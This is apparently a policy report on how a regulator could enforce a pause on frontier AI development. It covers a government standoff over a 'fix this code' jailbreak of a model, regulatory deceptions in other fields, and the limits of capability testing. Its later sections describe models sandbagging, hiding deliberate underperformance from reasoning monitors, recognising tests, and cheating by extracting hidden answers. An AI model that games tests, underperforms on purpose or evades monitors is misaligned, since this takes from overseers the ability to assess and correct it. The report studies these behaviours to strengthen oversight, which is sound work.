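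On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline while the Pentagon and the NSA decided whether to approve it. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

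### Where the evidence came from

Most of the public evidence about the safeguards comes from Anthropic.

| Claim | Who made it | Who else checked it |
|---|---|---|
| A simple request got Fable 5 past its safeguards | Amazon | The NSA, according to press reports; an outside expert also read Amazon's report |
| Weaker models could do the same things | Anthropic | Outside experts broadly agreed, but none appears to have published a repeat of the tests |
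| A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | CAISI tested the new safeguards, according to Anthropic; whether it confirmed the figure is unknown |
| CAISI considers the safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | Nobody in public |
| A group linked to China had already used the jailbreak | Unnamed sources | Nobody in public |

Amazon doesn't appear to have published its report. Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic showed it, gives the fullest description in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to review software with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues. The model refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

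Kahn (2026) explains in *'Fix this code'* that an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Moussouris regarded the request as ordinary defensive work. She has advised the government on cybersecurity, but she saw the report because Anthropic chose to show it to her.

Anthropic's first account of the report it believed was behind the order was milder than its second. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on June 12, described a demonstration that had found a few minor, previously known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that the model had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had already read the report when it made its first statement, so it may well have known about the exploit code and left it out.

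Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It tested at least eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that every one could reproduce the exploit. About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter, although Moussouris wrote that her colleagues hadn't yet read Amazon's paper. Anthropic's claim would be fairly easy to check, because anyone with the paper could try the same requests on models already on sale.

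Even if Anthropic was right about this technique, officials had reason to worry about others. They were concerned about everything the safeguards blocked, but Anthropic had measured only what one request got past them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer autonomous tasks within days. That finding was in Anthropic's own model card. Anthropic said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The other five companies' findings aren't public either, so those companies may have gone further than Amazon did.

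Anthropic then worked with the government to train the new classifier. The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic's announcement didn't include the number of attempts it was based on. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic said that the little that gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, so the safety of the fix also depends on whether that claim is true.

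Anthropic wrote that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's small testing unit, had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". That wording is Anthropic's summary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributed the claim to Anthropic, but quoted "extraordinarily strong" as the researchers' description. If the praise covered the old safeguards, as Anthropic's sentence suggests, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had considered too weak to leave in use. CAISI could have settled this by publishing its results, but officials had already told it to stop publishing assessments.

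Lutnick concluded in his June 26 letter that appropriate safeguards were in place, so the government was evidently satisfied with some of what it had seen. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

The government's case is no better documented. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter in their conversations.

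### Recklessness, or too little evidence

A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details, only a demand to take the model down.

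These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that Anthropic declined to withdraw the model at once, which officials could describe as a refusal and Anthropic as a request for evidence. The later fix partly supports the officials, since Anthropic found a way to block the technique once it was under pressure. But Moussouris had warned that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often.

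According to The Decoder, officials also complained that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for a government clearinghouse that could have approved it. This complaint is weaker because President Trump had signed the executive order planning the clearinghouse only a week before the release, and taking part was voluntary.

Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Bloomberg's copy of the letter confirms that Lutnick didn't explain the restriction in writing. But Anthropic had read what it believed was the underlying report, so it lacked the government's reasoning more than the technical facts.

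The government had skipped some of its usual checks. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to. His bureau had used a private notice to one company, and such notices don't require the sign-off that licence applications do. He denied that the order was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. But when lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). It is unclear whether CAISI had assessed the jailbreak before Lutnick sent the letter.

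Representative Pramila Jayapal called this ad hoc enforcement, and Keith Self, a Republican on the committee, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before giving it more money to enforce them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority for the order plausible and the facts unclear, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questioned whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

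An unpredictable process can also lead companies to tell a regulator less in the future. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company that expects to lose a product within hours of reporting a weakness has a reason to investigate it privately first. CNAS proposed that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, and judge how serious it is. If that process had existed in June, officials could themselves have tested Anthropic's claim about weaker models.

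### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company failed to do so, so these commitments have more force than an ordinary voluntary pledge.

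Anthropic published a more specific list of its own:

- It would give the government early access to models that "materially advance" capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the testing.
- It would quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
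- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It would work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

It had also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

These commitments would help a regulator assess a model before its release, but they would be much less useful in a pause. The published list leaves it unclear who decides whether a model advances the frontier or whether a jailbreak is significant. If Anthropic decides, the government may not hear of cases the company considers minor. The list also doesn't include reports on training runs or the company's internal use of its models. Nor does it clearly cover misbehaviour by Anthropic's own models in tests. Anthropic disclosed a month later that its models had already broken into other organisations' systems.

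### Why a halt on training would be harder to judge

Amazon told the government about the jailbreak two days after the release, so the government didn't need to hear about it from Anthropic. Amazon's report is more credible because it has a stake in Anthropic and stood to lose money if the model failed. The government also had people who could test the claim. But Anthropic supplied much of the case for lifting the controls, including the comparison with weaker models and the figure for the new classifier. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave it a strong reason to present the jailbreak as minor and, as Bove points out, to make peace with the administration.

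Amazon could find the jailbreak because Fable 5 was commercially available. During a pause in training, the disputed model might be unfinished or exist only inside the company, so no customer or investor could test it and call the White House. A company could still argue that its model was no more dangerous than its rivals', but those might be secret too.

The regulator would also face a less specific problem. In June, officials could point to a request that Fable 5 should have refused, and Anthropic could train a classifier to block it. A halt on training might instead rest on what a more capable future model could do, so blocking one request wouldn't show that training could safely continue.

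A mistaken decision to let training resume would also be harder to reverse. If Fable 5 had proved dangerous after July 1, Lutnick could have restored the controls, and Anthropic had cut off access in less than five hours in June. But once a regulator had wrongly let a company finish training a dangerous model, a later order couldn't reliably get rid of it.

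## How halts and limits fared in other fields when the regulated supplied the data

Governments in other fields have long enforced limits using data supplied by the people under the limit. In the four cases below, that data was false or incomplete, or someone broke the limit without saying so. All four were chosen because the breach was discovered, so they can show how a regulator is misled but not how often this happens, since accurate reports rarely attract investigators and undiscovered deceptions can't be studied.

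### Cruise's account of a crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

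The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires a report on such a crash within a day and an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its September 2024 settlement with Cruise, quotes the reporting form, which calls for "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's first two reports left out the dragging, and the company didn't file an updated report describing it until November 3, a month after the crash.

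Cruise had known about the dragging since the first morning. The fullest account of who knew what is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise filed with California's utilities commission (Cruise 2024). An engineer wrote about the dragging in a message at 3:45 a.m. It was discussed at two meetings that began before 7 a.m., and 109 people attended at least one of them. Notes from preparing for that morning's NHTSA briefing called it "the biggest issue". But during the briefing, the engineer showing the video paused it at the moment of impact and never restarted it. His internet connection was also failing, and nobody from Cruise told the officials what they had missed. The company sent them the full video about two and a half hours later.

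A paralegal wrote the one-day report, and he said he hadn't known about the dragging. Before filing the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One replied, "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal took this to mean there was no news about the incident either, and told the government there were no updates. No lawyer appears to have checked the report before he sent it.

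Incompetence may not fully explain the omission, because Cruise's lawyers defended it afterwards. One drafted an explanation for staff saying that the report was only meant to notify NHTSA of a crash, and a more senior lawyer approved it. Cruise never used the explanation, and Quinn Emanuel found it hard to reconcile with the form, which asks for post-crash details.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had licensed the cars, said in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the footage Cruise showed it on October 3 ended when the car first stopped. The DMV said it learned of the dragging that followed from another agency, which a spokesperson told CalMatters (2023) was NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played the whole video, or tried to, but a forensic review couldn't establish which version the officials saw. At a tense meeting two weeks later, one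 Cruise employee messaged another that they had shown the DMV the full video, "But they did not notice."

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

At the last briefing on October 3, Cruise played the full video without technical problems to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. One official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes and answered further questions. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video and were as surprised as the officials.

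So Cruise told the truth to officials who knew what to ask. It had planned to let "the video speak for itself" at every briefing, so regulators had to find the most important fact themselves. An AI company could do the same during a pause by handing over millions of pages of training records without mentioning the one experiment that mattered.

Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone is disputed. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and a fixation on correcting news reports that Cruise's car had caused the accident. It also argued that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be very unlikely to send the video to NHTSA the same day. But Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, and it didn't interview the regulators.

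Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence than a verdict would be. But it still undermines Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, because the firm's best evidence of good faith concerned the video and the charge concerned the written report.

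Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. Claims Journal (2024) reports that the California penalty was the maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days that Cruise withheld information. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, probably much less than the suspension cost. Cruise stopped driverless operations in every city, recalled the software in 950 cars and cut 24% of its workforce. By January 2024, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left. In the earlier deterrence formula, nearly all of Cruise's loss was L, the other consequences of getting caught, rather than F, the fine.

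A suspension would be a weaker threat during a pause, because the company's frontier work would already have stopped. The regulator would need another threat, such as a longer pause for the offender or a ban on selling its existing models.

The settlement required Cruise to report to NHTSA every 90 days on its operations, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures, and to meet with the agency every quarter. These requirements were to last two years, with a possible third. Cruise also reviewed all its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior engineer or safety chief and a regulatory lawyer approve every future report. The same rule would be useful in a pause because it makes it harder for a company to send the regulator a report by someone who doesn't know the facts.

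Cruise acknowledged that it had "failed to live up to the justifiable expectations of regulators", as quoted in IoT World Today's *Cruise Under DOJ Investigation Following Published Report on Self Driving Taxi Accident*. The California Public Utilities Commission (2024) has since widened what all driverless taxi operators must report to include cars that get stuck as well as collisions.

### Volkswagen's cars under test

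Volkswagen's deception was deliberate from the start. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer must show that the car's emissions stay within federal limits. Manufacturers do most of the testing themselves, in laboratories, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The law forbids a "defeat device", meaning anything that weakens the emissions controls in normal driving without an approved reason.

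From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and damage the lungs. The laboratory results were real measurements, but they did not show how much the cars polluted in normal use.

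Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the gap while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that had hoped to show that American diesels were clean. They drove three cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The results, published in May 2014, showed that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, made by another company, generally met the limit.

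Volkswagen then misled the regulators for more than a year. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that was supposed to fix the cars. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that the recall had done little. Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained the software only when the two agencies made clear that they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. The agencies could apply this pressure without first proving how the software worked, because Volkswagen needed their approval to sell the new models.

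The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States. The cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. American regulators began adding tests that manufacturers couldn't predict, and the European Union began requiring road tests with portable instruments.

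Independent researchers discovered the problem with Volkswagen's cars because they could obtain the cars and test them in a way the company didn't expect. Outsiders couldn't do the same with an AI company's unreleased models.

### Soviet whaling

The Soviet Union signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in 1946. Its rules set catch limits, protected some species entirely, and forbade killing undersized whales. Each country reported its own catches to a central bureau. Soviet fleets broke these rules for about 30 years. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* calls this arguably one of history's greatest failures of management.

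According to *Soviet illegal whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011), the Soviet Union reported killing 185,778 whales over 40 years in the Antarctic, but the corrected total is at least 338,336. About 45% of the whales it killed there therefore never appeared in its reports. The paper estimates that the Soviet Union killed around 180,000 whales illegally worldwide and caused several populations to crash.

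The totals for the North Pacific look much better, but they conceal some of the falsification. According to Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*, Soviet fleets killed at least 190,183 whales there between 1948 and 1979 and reported 169,638, about 11% fewer. *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016) explains that the fleets took protected species, altered the biological data to disguise undersized and nursing whales, and, to make the totals credible, reported more whales of the legal species than they had caught. A fleet that left 100 protected whales out of its report and added 100 legal ones it hadn't caught would still report the correct total.

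Figures for a single species can therefore be much less accurate. The Soviet Union reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere, but *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* puts the true number at nearly 18 times that.

An AI company that mislabelled its chips, as in the earlier example, could likewise report a correct total.

The fleets carried Soviet inspectors most of the time, but they worked mainly to help the ships meet their production targets under the state plan and routinely ignored illegal catches. From 1972 the factory ships also carried international observers, but according to *Soviet illegal whaling*, the illegal catches continued.

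Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how the crews got around their observers. A single observer was supposed to watch operations around the clock, but the crew needed him away for only half an hour, and often drew him off with a fake celebration and a bottle of vodka. Some observers also seem to have helped. Clapham told the magazine that Japanese observers would let a crew record three undersized whales as two larger ones, at a time when the Soviet Union was supplying Japan with whale meat.

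The observers may still have reduced the illegal catch. A crew that has to distract an observer before landing each illegal whale will probably land fewer than a crew with nobody to hide from. But these observers had too much to watch, and some came from Japan, which benefited from the whaling. Adding more observers from Japan would have helped only with the workload.

The Russian scientist Alexei Yablokov revealed the campaign in 1993, 45 years after it began. The introduction to a memoir by Berzin, a Soviet whale biologist, describes how other biologists then came forward to help correct the records. Several had taken considerable personal risks to preserve the real data, while people who had led the illegal whaling destroyed much of it. Ivashchenko later spent long hours in the state archives in Vladivostok to recover the true North Pacific figures, according to a column in the Vashon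 Beachcomber.

The true size of Soviet whale catches became public in 1993, when an international ban on commercial whaling had already been in force for seven years. Scientists could then correct the records, but it was far too late to enforce the old catch limits. The Soviet government could also hide so much more easily than a company could, because it controlled the fleets, the inspectors and the press.

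### The uncertified plasmid

In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread. NIH-funded researchers doing certain experiments therefore had to use bacteria and DNA carriers that the NIH had certified as unlikely to survive outside. Many of these carriers were plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply.

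Early in 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, led by Howard Goodman and William Rutter, was racing a group at Harvard to clone the rat gene for insulin, a step towards making human insulin in bacteria. Its researchers used a new plasmid, pBR322, which an NIH advisory committee had endorsed but the NIH director didn't certify until July. They repeated the work with a different plasmid that was already certified and announced their success in May, without mentioning the earlier attempt.

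The public learned of the breach in September, from an article by Nicholas Wade in *Science*. The researchers said they had misunderstood the approval process and taken the committee's endorsement for certification. They said they had destroyed the clones once they realised their mistake.

Their explanation is plausible, since the process had two steps and was new to everyone, but it is less convincing as a reason for leaving the first attempt out of the announcement. Destroying the clones, like deleting a forbidden AI model, couldn't erase what the researchers had learned.

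Nobody appears to have been harmed, and pBR322 became one of the most widely used plasmids in biology. When the NIH revised its guidelines in 1978, it required each institution's safety committee to include outsiders, though its reasons went beyond one laboratory's mistake.

### How the breaches came out

| Case | Likely motive | Time before it came out | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | To counter reports that its car caused the accident, while it hoped to expand | Hours for NHTSA, up to 10 days for the DMV | Cruise's own video, then one agency telling another |
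| Volkswagen | To sell diesels that could meet the limits only in tests | Over 5 years to the road tests, about 7 to the admission | University engineers |
| Soviet whaling | To meet production targets | 45 years | A Russian scientist, then former insiders |
| The plasmid | To win a scientific race | About half a year | A journalist |

Each discovery in these cases depended on evidence from outside the reports or a person willing to talk, and no regulator found the problem by reading the reports more carefully. The deceptions lasted longest where outsiders had the least evidence they could check. Whaling was harder to check than car emissions because outsiders could not easily count the whales that a factory ship had already processed in the Antarctic, whereas anyone could have bought a Volkswagen and measured its exhaust on the road, although it took years for somebody to try.

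A two-year pause would have ended before anyone discovered the Volkswagen software or the whaling. Detection may usually take even longer than the table suggests, because the table can't include deceptions that are still secret. A regulator would need to find a breach while the pause was still in force, or at least before the company could use what it had gained.

The two slowest discoveries involved the most deliberate deception. Volkswagen wrote software to deceive regulators, and the Soviet fleets invented catches to balance their books. Cruise and the San Francisco laboratory offered innocent explanations, although Cruise later admitted to a charge that contradicted its explanation. These cases only partly fit the LessWrong commenter's prediction of active deception, since confusion and haste did much to mislead outsiders in one case, and perhaps two.

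The cases also suggest that a secret can survive even when many people know it. The earlier calculation gave a 64% chance that at least one of 50 employees would report, assuming that each decided independently. At Cruise, more than 100 people had been told about the dragging before the first briefing, yet the written report went uncorrected for a month. Many of them probably assumed that somebody else had told the regulators. On the Soviet fleets, reporting the true catch abroad would have been dangerous, and the biologists who kept the real figures waited until the state that could punish them was gone. In both cases, each person's decision depended heavily on what everyone else did, so having more people who knew the truth raised the chance of exposure much less than the calculation suggests.

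An AI company under a pause might have any of the same motives: a product it couldn't sell honestly, a target to meet, a rival close behind or bad publicity to correct. Only Volkswagen's deception was plainly about selling a product. The San Francisco laboratory was racing for scientific credit as well as any commercial reward, and the Soviet crews were working to a state plan. Removing the profit from AI development therefore wouldn't remove every reason to mislead the regulator.

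## Whether capability tests can show what a company has built

A regulator running a pause could test a company's models itself, much as the West Virginia engineers tested Volkswagen's cars. But the regulator would often need to know that a model lacks an ability, and capability tests are much better at proving that a model has one.

### What a score can establish

In a capability test, the tester gives a model a set of tasks and compares its score with a threshold. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how involved in making a biological weapon, with a threshold of 80%, based on experts' answers. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released that September, scored 63%. But Astra's safety training makes it refuse many such questions, and its score is 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer.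 Whether Astra exceeds the threshold therefore depends on how OpenAI treats the refusals.

Refusals are one reason a score depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to bring out the most a model can do. A tester might try different prompts, give the model better tools or more time, or fine-tune it (train it a little further on chosen examples). OpenAI calls its results a "lower bound" because more elicitation could reveal abilities that its tests missed.

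Passing a capability test shows that a model can do the task, but failing shows only that it didn't do the task with the prompts, tools and time it was given. To put an upper bound on the model's capabilities, a tester would have to rule out success under every other combination, including methods that nobody has invented yet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) concludes that setting such a bound is "not currently feasible".

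A low score can still be useful evidence. If skilled testers spend months on a model with full access and it falls far short of the threshold, it probably can't do the work. The regulator could also set the threshold well below the level it is worried about, to leave room for what the testers missed. But outside testers often get far less time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra, while OpenAI's own engineers had far longer to learn how to get good work out of it.

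### One model, three results

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach, than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

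METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gives over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

Each way of counting has some merit. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding and exploiting a flaw in the test also takes skill. If a pause banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, Sol would be legal under METR's usual rule and illegal under the other two. The regulator would have to choose the scoring rule before seeing any results, because afterwards the company would know which rule to argue for.

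The test also has only five tasks, out of 228, that are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, so its results become unstable around that level. METR still judged that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, but it based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

### Which model the tester gets

OpenAI gave METR access to the final version of Sol and a "railfree" version through a connection to OpenAI's servers. A tester who can't examine the model's files has to trust the company to connect it to the right model. Apollo tested what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. A company may submit an unfinished model simply to avoid delaying the release, but the finished model may be more capable, even if the company calls the tested version representative.

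Comparing hashes would catch a switch to a different version after the test, but it wouldn't reveal a better model that the company never submitted. CAISI didn't have this problem with Fable 5, which was already on sale.

### Sandbagging by the developer or the model

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report considers two kinds. People could instruct a model to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities, or the model could do so by its own choice, perhaps to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. A model that chose to sandbag during a pause could help its developer resume work without the developer knowing that the model had underperformed.

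Training can also hide an ability by accident. A company that tries to remove a dangerous skill may only stop the model from displaying it, and then honestly report that the fix worked.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests, and the other three were honest but could have odd habits, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify the sandbagging models without training any of the models further. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly suspecting all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

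Fine-tuning was more useful than that result suggests. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test consistently restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. This would matter less to a regulator enforcing a capability ceiling, who could act on the higher score whatever the explanation, than to a prosecutor trying to show that a company had lied.

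The game was small, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues consider the game a fair stand-in for a case where a developer sets out to fool testers, but they warn that sandbagging that a model develops on its own might be harder to undo.

Psychologists have a much simpler check for people who fake memory problems. On a multiple-choice test, someone who knows nothing should score about as well as a guesser, so a much lower score suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, a guesser would get 12 or fewer right only about once in a thousand tries. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models and found that, when told to underperform, they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The check would also miss a model that underperformed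 only enough to score just below a threshold. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, still far better than guessing.

### When the reasoning gives less away

Testers can also look for sandbagging in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this record was one of the only ways OpenAI and outside testers could piece together the Hugging Face attack.

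OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information and it has more control over what it writes in that reasoning. In the dangerous-knowledge test, OpenAI also told both models to hide their underperformance. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to hide deliberate underperformance, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

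These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra would do so without being told to. In one partial exception, Astra wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Astra also seems to need written reasoning less than Sol does. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra's time horizon on mathematics problems without written reasoning was about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

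Blumenthal asked OpenAI why it had released Astra when it knew the model was better at evading monitoring, and what it had done to assess whether changes to the model's design would make oversight harder. OpenAI has said publicly that the release was justified because Astra behaves better than Sol, and that it is "quite confident" the design changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Outsiders will find this hard to check without access to the training runs.

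### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI reports that this ability grows with every generation, so a test environment that was realistic enough for one model may not be for the next. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore didn't count Astra's low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that it was safe. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within months.

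Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their performance seemed to depend a lot on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference.

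Anthropic's Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive to being told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that the model's cheating rate in one rigged task fell from 34% to 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The rate for Fable 5.1 barely changed. peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test was measuring, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

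These three studies concern how a model behaves, whereas a capability test measures what it can do. Test awareness would spoil a capability test only if the model then held back, and none of the studies shows a model doing that unprompted. Still, a regulator deciding whether to lift a pause would want to know both how a model behaves and what it can do, and a model must recognise a test to choose to underperform on it.

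### Tests as an alarm during a pause

Tests could be more useful for spotting change than for measuring the most a model can do. If a pause restricts both training and research, companies' models shouldn't get much better. Scher proposes that outside testers keep evaluating them, because an unexplained rise in capability would suggest that somebody was making forbidden progress. Such testing is attractive when inspectors can see little of a company's work, because the regulator wouldn't need to know how the progress was made.

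Test scores could rise for innocent reasons. The company may have built better tools around an old model, or the testers may have become better at drawing out its abilities. The regulator could check this by keeping a copy of the old model from before the pause and testing it again with the new methods. If its score rose by as much as the newer model's, the improvement came from those methods.

Capability tests could also miss a more capable model. Sol's time horizon under METR's usual rule has a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours, so a successor with twice the horizon might not stand out. Tests that models have already mastered can't measure further progress. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and a much better model would get the same score.

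Above all, the regulator has to see the improved model. Scher notes that the method can't work when development is entirely secret. A test shortly before release might still expose the violation, but only after the company had benefited from the model internally. Even when a test suggests a violation, Scher treats the result only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can reliably predict how much capability a given amount of compute and research should produce.

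### Better tests and what they require

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the results harder to manipulate, and most of them require the company's cooperation.

| Remedy | What it would help to reveal | What the company must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Private test questions | High scores that come from having seen the questions | Access to the model |
| Fine-tuning by the tester | Hidden abilities, whatever the reason they are hidden | A copy of the model that the tester can train |
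| Tests of internal models | Abilities that no released model has | The models, and an honest list of them |
| Review of training records | Forbidden research, or training meant to lower test scores | Complete records |

The tester can write private questions without the company's help. OpenAI did something similar when it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, because it worried that Astra had already been exposed to ExploitBench's material. But if the tester sends its questions to the company's servers, the company can record them, so they may be private only the first time they are used.

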